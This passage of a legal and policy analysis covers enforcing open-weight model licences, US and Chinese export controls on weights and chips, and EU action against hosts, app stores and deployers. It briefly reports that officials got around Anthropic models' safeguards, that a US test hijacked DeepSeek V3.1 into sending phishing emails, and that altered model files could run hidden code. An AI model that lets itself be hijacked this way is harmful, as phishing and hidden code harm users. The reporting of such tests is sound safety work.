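*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the leading American case. Robert Jacobsen ran a free software project for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of its files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that the licence required. A trial judge thought Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract, which would have made it hard to get an order to stop the copying. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the licence permitted copying "provided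 that" the user met its terms, so anyone who ignored them infringed copyright. The case went back to the trial judge, who again refused an immediate order because Jacobsen had not shown enough evidence of harm. In 2010 Katzer settled for $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on using the files.

German courts have enforced the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes software covered by it, or a program based on that software, to provide the source code. Harald Welte, who wrote part of the Linux operating system, sued the German subsidiary of Sitecom, which sold routers containing his code without the source code or the licence text. In 2004 a Munich court banned Sitecom from distributing his code without them. It held that the licence ended automatically when Sitecom broke its terms, so every later sale infringed copyright.

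Two years later, D-Link argued before a Frankfurt court that the GPL was invalid. The court replied that D-Link would then have had no permission at all, and ordered it to pay Welte's costs, including those of buying and examining the device. In 2007 Welte also won against Skype, then a Luxembourg company, over an internet telephone that contained his code. Being based abroad did not protect Skype, because it had sold the phone in Germany.

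*Entr'Ouvert v. Orange*, in France, took much longer. Entr'Ouvert, a small cooperative, offered its login software free under the GPL or for a fee under a commercial licence. Orange built the free version into a system for the French government's public-services website without meeting the GPL's terms. Entr'Ouvert sued in 2011. French courts first held that a dispute between the parties to a licence was a matter of contract law, so Entr'Ouvert could not sue for infringement. In 2022 France's highest civil court overturned this, relying on a decision of the EU's Court of Justice that software owners must have the full protection of copyright law even against their own licensees. In 2024 the Paris appeals court awarded Entr'Ouvert €800,000, made up of €500,000 for lost income, €150,000 for Orange's profits and €150,000 for harm to the cooperative's reputation and similar interests.

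In China, the company Luohe sued over VirtualApp, which lets one phone app run inside another. The defendants had used it in their own app without publishing their source code. In 2021 a court in Shenzhen treated VirtualApp's licence, the GPL, as a contract and held that the defendants' permission ended when they broke its terms. It found infringement, ordered them to stop offering the app and awarded 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A Guangzhou court decided a related case the same way and let Luohe sue without the outside programmers who had contributed code.

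### From source code to harmful use

These cases show that a free licence can be binding, that judges in several countries will order a company to stop violating it, and that a developer can win against a foreign company that distributes copies locally. But all of them involved software that was undoubtedly under copyright. When D-Link attacked the licence, the Frankfurt court replied that without it D-Link had no permission to distribute the software. That reply would not work against a company distributing weights that copyright does not protect, because the company would not need permission.

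Enforcement also depends on the type of condition. Requirements to give credit or supply source code apply to copying and distributing the software, acts that copyright controls. A ban on using the model to write malware or give unlicensed medical advice applies to what the user does with it afterwards.

*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) suggests how an American court would treat such a ban. Blizzard's terms for its game *World of Warcraft* prohibited players from using bots to play for them. The appeals court held that a player who used one broke a promise to Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright, because the ban had no close connection with copying. A developer could try to avoid this result by writing "provided that" into its licence, as in *Jacobsen*, but the ban might still lack that connection, because a computer makes the same temporary copies of the weights whether or not the question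 it answers is harmful.

A German court might be more receptive, since the Munich judges accepted that a licence can end automatically when the user breaks it. If the licence ended permission at the first forbidden use, all later copying would be unauthorised. Meta's licence instead allows Meta to end the permission, so the permission continues until Meta discovers the breach and acts. The Kimi K3 licence gives permission "subject to" its conditions, one of which is to obey applicable law. Read literally, that condition would make almost any legal violation by the user a copyright infringement, so a judge would probably look for a narrower interpretation.

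Contract law is therefore the more natural basis for enforcing a ban on harmful use. In the United States, however, federal copyright law overrides state contract claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In 2024 Judge William Alsup applied this rule against X, which had sued a company for collecting public posts from its website. X did not own the posts, and he held that it was trying to create a private copyright system through its terms. American appeals courts disagree about how far the rule goes. Some almost never let it override a contract, but in 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that it barred Genius, a lyrics website, from suing Google for breach of contract over copied lyrics that Genius did not own.

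Henderson and Lemley think bans on training competing models are the most vulnerable under this rule and bans on harmful use the least, because bans on harmful use protect people rather than a market position. The rule could matter even in Singapore, where a judge applying California law to a Llama licence might have to consider whether US federal law overrode the claim. A licence governed by Chinese or Singapore law does not have this problem.

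### Getty Images and weights trained abroad

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the developer was defending a copyright claim rather than bringing one. Getty, an American photo agency, sued the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion for training it on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training during the trial in 2025 because it could not show that any of the training had happened in Britain.

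Getty continued with a claim about the finished model. British law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy" of a work, including an object made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights, which anyone in Britain could download, were such a copy.

In November 2025 the High Court judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that a file can be an "article" under this law even though it is not a physical object. But she held that the model's weights, though trained using copies of the photographs, were not themselves a copy, because they neither stored nor reproduced the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over early versions of the model that sometimes produced its watermark. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal against her ruling on infringing copies.

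A Munich court took a different view a week after the Getty judgment. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that OpenAI's models could repeat the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that a model's weights contain copies of lyrics it has memorised in this way. The decisions are partly compatible, since nobody had shown that Stable Diffusion's weights contained Getty's photographs. But the Munich judges were much more willing to treat weights that can reproduce a work as a copy of it.

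If that view prevails, songwriters and publishers could object to distributing weights in Germany even if the developer's licence allows it. They might be more willing to sue than the developer, but they would sue to protect their income, and a model that memorised no lyrics could be just as dangerous.

Judge Smith's ruling does not settle whether a developer owns its weights, but it could help a developer that does. If a file is an "article", an unlicensed copy of protected weights would be an infringing copy, and the developer could take legal action in Britain against a company that knowingly imported or distributed it.

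### A breach by the Singapore company

Suppose the Chinese developer's licence forbids medical advice without review by a doctor, specifies Chinese law and requires all disputes to be heard in the courts of the developer's home city. The Singapore company accepted the licence when it downloaded the weights. Its service then gave medical advice that no doctor had reviewed, and the German user was injured.

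The developer can sue for breach of contract in China. Because the company agreed to the Chinese court's jurisdiction, a Singapore court would probably enforce a Chinese judgment for a sum of money. It would not enforce a Chinese order to stop the service. The developer would have to ask a Singapore court for that order, and the company could object that the contract requires the dispute to be heard in China. The developer would have been better off with a clause that also let it sue in other countries.

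Money is easier to collect but hard to justify, because the developer gave the model away and so can't claim a lost fee, and the injury happened to somebody else. In 2014 a Cologne appeals court valued the unpaid licence fee at zero for a photograph that the owner let people use free for non-commercial purposes. A radio station had used it non-commercially but cut out the photographer's name. Entr'Ouvert received so much more because it also sold commercial licences, which gave the judges a price to use. A developer could instead write a fixed payment for each breach into its licence, though courts in many countries will reduce or refuse one that is far larger than any real loss.

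A copyright claim could produce an order to stop, but only under the law of a country where somebody copied the weights. German users of a hosted service receive the model's answers, not its weights, so German copyright law is of little use unless the company runs the model on servers in Germany. The developer had permitted the original download from the United States. The remaining option is Singapore law, because the company stores and runs the model there, but the developer would have to show that the weights have a human author.

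The injured user is not a party to the licence. Singapore law lets an outsider enforce a contract term if the contract expressly allows this or if the term was meant to benefit a person or group that the contract identifies. Chinese law has a similar but narrower rule. The ban on unreviewed medical advice protects patients in a general way, but most developers would not intend it to let every patient in the world sue under the licence.

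One American case may make it easier for people who don't own the software to enforce its licence. Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity, sued the television maker Vizio in California for source code that the GPL, an open-source licence, required Vizio to share. It sued as a buyer of Vizio's televisions, not as an owner of the software. In 2023 the judge refused to end the case before trial, so buyers could at least argue that the licence was meant to benefit them. Even a win for the charity might not carry over to AI licences, because the GPL entitles people who receive the program to its source code, while no particular person is owed anything under a use policy.

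The breach could still help the user in an ordinary injury claim, whichever law governs the claim, because it is evidence that the company knew the developer considered unreviewed medical advice dangerous. It may also help the user in a claim against the developer, which must have foreseen this use in order to forbid it. The developer cannot rely on the licence's exclusion of liability, because the user never agreed to it.

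A regulator cannot sue under the licence either, because neither the AI Office nor a German authority is a party to it. They have to rely on their own powers.

### Why developers rarely sue

A developer first has to discover a breach of its licence, and it cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open can run on two desktop computers. If someone ran it that way to write malware, Meta would have no record of it. Licence enforcement is therefore mostly limited to users who offer a public service or cause harm that somebody investigates.

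Even when the developer knows of a breach, it has little to gain from suing. A lawsuit abroad is expensive, the damages may be close to nothing, and businesses may avoid a model whose developer sues its users. In the running case, the developer would also have to prove that its own model produced the harmful advice, and the injured user could then use that proof against the developer.

Henderson and Lemley add that AI companies across the industry have a reason to avoid suing over their terms. They train their models on material from websites whose terms often prohibit it. If they persuaded courts to enforce such terms strictly, website owners could use the same rulings against them, while a loss would establish that the terms are worthless.

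In 2023, after copies of the first Llama model had appeared on unofficial sites, Meta sent notices demanding their removal under US copyright law. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices. When somebody contests such a notice, the sender usually has to sue to keep the material offline. In a lawsuit, Meta would have had to show that it owned a copyright in the weights.

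Developers are more likely to sue over terms that protect their income. If a large hosting company sold access to Kimi K3 without the required agreement, Moonshot would lose a fee that it could estimate from its agreements with other hosts. It would also know whom to sue, because the service would be on public sale. Many large hosts will comply without a lawsuit because they want early access to the next model. A small firm that uses one old version for a forbidden purpose lacks this incentive, since it needs nothing more from the developer.

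Some legislators nevertheless rely on licences. The California AI Transparency Act requires AI companies to put responsible-use terms in their licences, and the US agency that questioned Meta in 2024 considered having the government approve licences before release. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to prohibit harmful uses directly. They see an advantage in weak licences, because companies also write terms that bar competitors from building rival models and researchers from testing for flaws.

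A statute would bind everyone within its reach, including users who never accepted the licence. It would also let a public authority act when the developer prefers not to. But a statute has no force of its own abroad, whereas a contract can still bind a company in Singapore that accepted it. Against a company with assets only there, a licence that chose Singapore's courts, set a fixed payment for each breach and named the people it was meant to protect could be easier to enforce than a German law. However, developers have little commercial reason to write such a licence.

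## Using export controls on model weights and computing power

Export controls are laws that require a licence from a government, rather than from the developer, before anyone sends listed goods, software or technology abroad. The government can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it and punish anyone who ignores them. An export authority can act before anyone abroad has the model or the chips to run it, whereas fines and damages come after a breach or an injury.

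### How a control follows a product abroad

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled items. Each entry gives the reasons for control, and the exporter checks whether any of them applies to the destination country. If one does, the exporter needs a licence or an exception. Even an unlisted item can need a licence if the buyer is on a blacklist or will use it for certain weapons.

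US export controls still apply to an item after it leaves the country. If a Malaysian distributor sends an American chip on to China, the shipment is a re-export and needs the same permission as one from California. A foreign product with American parts can also need a licence, usually if the controlled parts make up more than a quarter of its value.

The foreign direct product rule goes further because it covers some goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, even if the goods contain no American parts. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the United States can require a licence for a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer.

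In 2020 BIS used this rule to cut Huawei off from such suppliers. Seagate, an American company, kept selling its foreign-made hard drives to Huawei. It had decided that the rule did not apply after considering only the last stage of manufacturing, and in 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million.

### When access to a service is an export

The US Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that a company renting out computing power does not export the computers when a foreign customer uses them over the internet. The same reasoning suggests that a developer does not export a model by answering foreign users' questions, since the weights stay on its servers. An answer could still be an export if it contained controlled technical information. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States also counts as an export to that employee's country.

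Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling them remote access. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explicit power over such access.

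In November, without waiting for that bill to become law, BIS issued a rule that controls the chips in the data centre instead of the customer's connection to them. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing limits through third countries, and disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) is a law firm's summary of the control. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that buys chips for local customers and then takes on a large Chinese one may need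 a licence even though the chips have not moved.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counting linked data centres together. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. At a realistic training speed of 4×10^14 operations per second each, they would take about a year to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to fine-tune large models, but not enough to train a leading one quickly.

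### US controls on model weights

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule restricted chips worldwide and created the first control-list entry for model weights, 4E091, which covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights to most countries, with an exception for companies based in the United States and a group of close allies. A foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with US technology.

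The entry did not cover published weights, so developers needed no permission to publish their models. BIS judged that the benefits of allowing publication outweighed the risks at the time. The rule was therefore mainly a way to stop rivals from obtaining unpublished weights.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most companies had to start complying. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and allied governments. The rule formally remained in place for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule removed most of it, including entry 4E091. As of December 2026, the US list has no entry specifically for model weights. The replacement covers chips and data centres and keeps the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips in force worldwide.

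The US government can still restrict a model that has no entry on the control list. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the week of their release. Officials had found ways around the models' safeguards, according to Chow (2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*), possibly because it had no reliable way to separate foreign users from American ones. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day.

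Here the government treated use of a hosted service as something it could control, even though the weights never left the company. BIS can require an individual company to get a licence for a particular product without first publishing a rule, as it did with Nvidia for two chips in 2022.

### China's October 2026 proposal

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, proposed adding 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI. They include models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal was still a draft in early December.

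China's proposed export controls would ban the export of 14 technologies in AI, biomedicine and photovoltaics and restrict the export of 26 others. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists core technology of models trained on sensitive national data among the banned items, along with agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The ban would also cover AI that generates and alters malicious code by itself, while AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the restrictions on general-purpose models are aimed at the top-ranked ones.

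In a Q&A, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), MOFCOM explained that an export occurs when restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad counts as an export, but giving foreigners access through an API, app, website or online software does not. Neither does putting a lightweight version on a user's own device.

The ministry promises to license open-source releases automatically, more or less as soon as the developer applies. A Chinese company that runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad could also get an automatic licence. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper.

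Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the announcement that opened the consultation, applies this requirement to transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and cases where a foreign party takes over the technology's owner. Exporters must state the recipient, destination, use and price on the form. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites a report by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing.

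This table compares how the two countries treat the main ways of supplying a model.

| What the developer does | US rules, December 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes weights for anyone to download | No licence | Automatic licence if the technology is restricted; no licence if it is already public |
| Sends unpublished weights to a foreign company | No list entry for weights, but the buyer, the intended use or an individual order can create a licence requirement | Licence if restricted; no export if banned |
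| Lets foreigners use a hosted model | Normally not an export, but the government restricted two models in June 2026 | Outside the controls on restricted models |
| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | The chips may need a licence | Automatic licence available if restricted |

The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model's weights, but under the draft a Chinese developer would probably need an export licence to send it unpublished weights of a restricted model. Testing the model through an API would avoid this problem. But a developer could not easily claim that Chinese law prevented it from supplying a corrected open model, because it could publish the new version under an automatic licence.

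### Licences with security conditions

An export authority can attach conditions on the buyer's conduct when it approves a sale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let two Gulf companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

BIS set more detailed conditions in January 2026, when it agreed to consider sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's H200. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before shipment. The Chinese buyer needed procedures for checking its customers and preventing unauthorised remote use. The seller also had to certify that the sales would not leave American customers short of chips.

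These conditions deal with theft, military use and unauthorised access, but a licence could also impose AI safety duties. BIS could allow a data centre to buy chips only if it agreed to report serious incidents, or to run the largest models only after an outside evaluation. The buyer would accept these duties in its contract with the seller, and the government could refuse the next shipment if the buyer broke them. A Singapore company that ignored a German regulator might take the threat of losing chips seriously.

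The November rule gives BIS more opportunities to do this. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States or has an American ultimate parent. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS justified the rule by the risk of diversion, so safety conditions would be a new use of the power.

A condition on weights would be harder to enforce than one on chips. A data centre needs replacement chips and technical support for years, but a customer that has received a model's weights may need nothing more from the developer. The customer can also copy the weights in minutes. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

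### Detecting and punishing breaches

BIS learns of breaches from shipping records, informers, companies that report themselves, and officials who visit foreign buyers to check that the goods are still there. An inspector can count chips in a building, but needs customer records to find out who is using them remotely. The November rule therefore requires data-centre operators to find out who ultimately owns their customers. A Chinese company could conceal its identity by using a local company, or spread its work across unlinked data centres.

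The rule also covers existing arrangements. A data centre that already provides significant computing power to Chinese companies has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if it wants to continue. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past arrangements contestable, so an operator may challenge a penalty for what it did before November.

Anyone who deliberately breaks US export law can face 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction without showing intent. In 2025 a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme to send at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China and other places where exports required a licence. The same year, Singapore charged three men with fraud under its own law for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up.

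BIS can put a foreign company on a blacklist, after which nobody may send it American items, or foreign-made items covered by US rules, without a licence. This sanction does not depend on arresting anyone or collecting money, and it needs no help from a foreign court, which is a large advantage over a European fine. It works only on a company that needs American technology and cannot get it from smugglers.

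### Published weights and free speech

US export rules generally do not apply to technology and software that anyone can get without restriction, including by download. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has made exceptions, and since 2020 it has required a licence in some cases to post files for 3D-printing guns. BIS could write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models, but it would probably have to defend it against a constitutional free speech challenge.

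The main precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional, because officials could block publication without firm limits or prompt review by a court. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's decision, and the government relaxed the rules before a new ruling. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

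These decisions still allow some restrictions on code. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did, not the ideas in it.

Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because programmers read each other's code to learn how it works and nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Henderson and Lemley argue in the context of copyright that weights have no human author, which would also help the government against a free-speech challenge. A publisher could answer that the Constitution protects people who distribute information as well as those who write it. The Supreme Court took a broad view of that protection in 2011, when it struck down limits on selling data about doctors' prescriptions.

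No US court appears to have ruled on a licence requirement for publishing weights. A court would be more likely to uphold a narrow rule, based on evidence that a particular model gave serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, than one based only on the amount of computation. The government would also have to decide licence applications quickly and let developers appeal. Controls on private transfers of closed weights raise fewer free-speech difficulties, since the developer is not trying to address the public.

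China's exemption for public technology is the ministry's own policy, and no American-style constitutional ruling prevents the ministry from narrowing it. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

### Whether export controls protect people abroad

The Anthropic episode is the best evidence of how quickly export controls can work. One order to a company on American territory stopped a hosted service worldwide within days. The EU's AI Office would normally need weeks or months to stop a service, unless it used interim measures, and its order would apply only in the EU.

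However, the exporting country decides when to impose export controls and when to lift them. The Commerce Department imposed these controls over American national security concerns and lifted them after its own review. No European authority could have imposed them or kept them in place. Foreign customers with legitimate uses also lost access to the models.

National security and the safety of foreign users overlap. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) says it wants to keep AI under human control and keep dangerous tools away from criminals, which would benefit people everywhere. But governments don't restrict a model's export because it gives careless medical advice. A government may also allow an export that puts foreigners at risk if the sale brings money or influence, or block a useful model to keep an advantage over a rival.

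Opponents of controls on weights also argue that restrictions by one country mainly help developers in other countries, and that researchers need open models to find flaws. In 2024, the US agency that had questioned Meta about open models recommended monitoring the risks instead of restricting publication.

Supporters of controls reply that acting early matters for published weights precisely because no later order can retrieve the copies. They would require export licences only for the few most capable models. They think a delay of some months is useful even if a competitor eventually publishes something similar, since companies can use the time to repair software that the model could attack. They also point out that other countries can join in, as the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023 by restricting exports of chipmaking machines. For closed models, a licence requirement gives developers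 a reason to protect the weights from theft.

The argument about acting early is sound, but neither country has the kind of control it supports. The United States exempts published weights, and China, which produces the best open models, proposes to license new open releases almost automatically. A joint requirement to test the most capable models before publication would improve safety much more than either country's present rules. In the meantime, chip controls are easier to enforce. AsiaOne reports that they have helped keep American companies ahead, although Chinese developers are finding ways around them.

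### The running case under both countries' rules

The weights in the running case are public, so US export law does not stop the American repository from sending them to Singapore. Under China's draft, weights published before the final catalogue takes effect would be outside the controls. If a new version's technology is on the draft list, the developer has to register a release made before that date and would need an automatic licence for one made after it. The Singapore company's service to Germans is not an export from China. The US government has more influence over that company's hardware, because a US licence must now be in place before a Singapore firm without an American parent can receive more advanced chips. BIS could attach safety conditions to that licence, but the German user has no right to ask for them and would get no compensation from them.

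## Acting against hosts, app stores and local deployers

Countries apply export controls to models and chips that leave their territory. The country where people use a model can act against the companies that supply it there. These include repositories that offer the weights for download, cloud companies that run the model, and local businesses that build it into their own services. Many of these companies have staff or assets in Europe, so an order against them is much easier to enforce than one against a developer in Hangzhou.

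### Choosing a target

The table lists the main options in the EU. The times are rough estimates that assume the company does not go to court.

| Target | Legal basis | Speed | What stops | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository that hosts the weights | Notice or order under the Digital Services Act | Days or weeks | New downloads from that site | Copies on other sites |
| Cloud company that runs the model | The same, or the cloud company's own terms | Hours, once the company decides to act | The service, for all its users | A different cloud company, or private hardware |
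| App store | Notice or order under the Digital Services Act | Weeks or months | New installations in one country | The service's website |
| Internet provider | Court order, or a regulator's order if national law allows it | Weeks or months | Visits to a named site from one country | A VPN, which disguises the user's location, or a new web address |
| Payment company | Sanctions and special laws, such as those on gambling; otherwise the company's own terms | Days | Paid subscriptions | Other ways to pay; free services lose nothing |
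| Business that uses the model | The AI Act, data protection law and injury law | Weeks or months | That business's use | Other businesses carry on |

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries, also covers foreign ones that offer services in the EU. A host is not liable for illegal material it stores for others as long as it does not know about the material. Once it knows, it must promptly remove the material or block access, or it can lose this protection. The definition of illegal content includes information about products or services that break EU law, so an authority could argue that weights published in breach of the AI Act qualify. No court appears to have ruled on this.

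Under Article 16 of the DSA, anyone can send a host a notice explaining why something is illegal, and the host then decides whether it is. Under Article 9, a court or authority that has already found something illegal can send the host an order, but its power to do so must come from another law. For AI systems, that can be the EU's law on product inspections. If a system poses a serious risk and nothing else works, a national authority can order a website to remove content about it, and can have access to the site restricted if the operator refuses. This power suits a chatbot better than a set of weights, because weights are a model rather than a system. The Commission's own orders on general-purpose models bind only the provider.

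Britain's Online Safety Act provides broader powers against intermediaries. Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop working with a site, or to order internet providers and app stores to block it.

Blocking a whole repository to stop one model would cut off thousands of lawful models and probably would not stop people from getting the targeted one. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but developers there get many of the same models from mirror sites or from ModelScope, a repository run by Alibaba.

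### The DeepSeek app in Italy, Germany and South Korea

In 2025, three data protection regulators acted against DeepSeek's chatbot over the company's handling of personal data, not the safety of its models.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted first. It questioned DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 and ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data two days later. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, as the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records, but the website still worked and registered users could still log in. The order bound only the two DeepSeek companies, so internet providers did not have to block the service. The ban was still in force a year later, according to Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. DeepSeek appointed an EU representative in May 2025 only after the Greek authorities forced it to.

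On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did not comply, so on 27 June she sent Apple and Google notices about the apps under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

Both companies refused to block the DeepSeek app. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection wrote in her annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, that she would complain through the stores' internal procedures and might then go to an out-of-court dispute body. Christakis and Raj (2026) found in *DeepSeek One Year Later* that the app was still in the German stores in January 2026.

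Christakis thinks Kamp was wrong to rely on the EU's rules about transferring personal data abroad. Under the EU regulators' own guidelines, no transfer takes place when a foreign company collects data directly from users in Europe, as DeepSeek does. Other duties still apply, including the duty to keep the data secure, which the Garante had cited. The criticism is strong for the data that users type into the app, but weaker for Kamp's complaint that DeepSeek passes data on to other Chinese companies, since that looks more like a transfer.

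South Korea got much more from DeepSeek. The app entered the market on 15 January 2025, and the regulator soon discovered that it was sending prompts to Volcano Engine, a Chinese cloud company, without users' consent. At the regulator's request, DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean stores on 15 February, though people who already had it could keep using it. On 24 April the regulator recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine and appoint a representative in South Korea. If DeepSeek accepted within ten days, the recommendations would count as an official order, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek accepted, and the app returned on 28 April. The regulator said only that DeepSeek had followed its recommendations at least in part, according to The Sun's *DeepSeek available to download again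 in South Korea after suspension*.

Christakis attributes the difference partly to the South Korean regulator's record, which includes ordering companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. The regulators' demands also differed. South Korea let DeepSeek keep sending data abroad if users could refuse, which required a new privacy policy and some changes to the app. Berlin objected to the data being in China at all, and DeepSeek could have satisfied Berlin only by finding a safeguard against Chinese government access or storing the data elsewhere.

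It is hard to tell how much the European measures reduced use of the chatbot. Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek's downloads rose 960% worldwide in nine months while its share of Western markets stayed low. They attribute the low share to regulation, but it could also be explained by Western users already having ChatGPT. Outside China, DeepSeek's largest shares were in Belarus (56%), Cuba (49%) and Russia (43%), where OpenAI does not offer its service.

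### Why the weights stayed available

None of these measures affected DeepSeek's weights. Microsoft and Amazon added the R1 model to their cloud services on 29 and 30 January 2025, as the Garante was acting against the chatbot. An Italian company could therefore use the same model through an American supplier, or download it and send no data to China. Christakis counted more than 1,000 models derived from R1 on Hugging Face.

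That helps a privacy regulator, because the data no longer goes to China, but it does little for a safety regulator, because flaws in the weights remain wherever the model runs. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V3.1 on its own computers in 2025, it hijacked the model into sending phishing emails in 48% of attempts, compared with none for GPT-5. Derived models can also add new dangers. Security researchers found no problems in the official R1 files on Hugging Face, but they did find altered versions that could run hidden code on the user's computer.

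Deleting the weights from a repository would still make them somewhat harder to find and stop careless users from downloading a version known to be dangerous.

### Duties of the business that uses the model

A German company cannot avoid EU law by using a foreign model. If it uses an AI system in its work, it is a deployer under the AI Act, so it must not use the system for a banned purpose and must disclose any deepfakes it creates. From December 2027, a company using a stand-alone high-risk system must also follow the instructions for use, assign competent staff to oversee the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the company thinks the system has become dangerous, it will also have to stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

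The Act also requires a deployer that discovers a serious incident to inform the provider first. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it must take over the provider's duty to report the incident to the authorities.

A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. For example, a recruitment agency that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the provider's duties. It must manage the system's risks, write technical documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements, even if it knows little about how a developer in China trained the model.

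An EU company that imports a foreign high-risk system has to check that the provider has done this work and appointed a representative. If the provider hasn't, the importer may not sell the system. This could be more effective than a fine, because the provider has to produce the documents before it can sell through an importer.

### Passing the duties up the chain

These duties give local businesses a reason to demand help from their suppliers. A buyer can insist on test results, notice before the supplier changes the model, prompt incident reports, and a promise to cover the buyer's losses (an indemnity). The AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers must give. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

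Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. A business that downloads a model under the MIT licence gets no promises from the developer, because the licence disclaims all liability. The obvious company to ask for protection is the host that runs the model, under a contract the developer may never know exists. Cooley notes that businesses running open weights themselves may have no indemnity for harmful or discriminatory outputs, while companies that host such models for others may offer contractual protection and support.

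Even a good indemnity protects a buyer only as far as the supplier can pay, and a small buyer usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms. A contract can still make a remedy easier to get. For example, a German company can require a Singapore supplier to accept arbitration, then collect on an award in Singapore.

Cooley also advises businesses to plan for a model becoming unavailable or illegal to use. This means keeping the rest of their software separate enough from the model that they can switch to another one. A regulator can act faster against a model if its users have prepared to replace it.

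### Government bans and procurement

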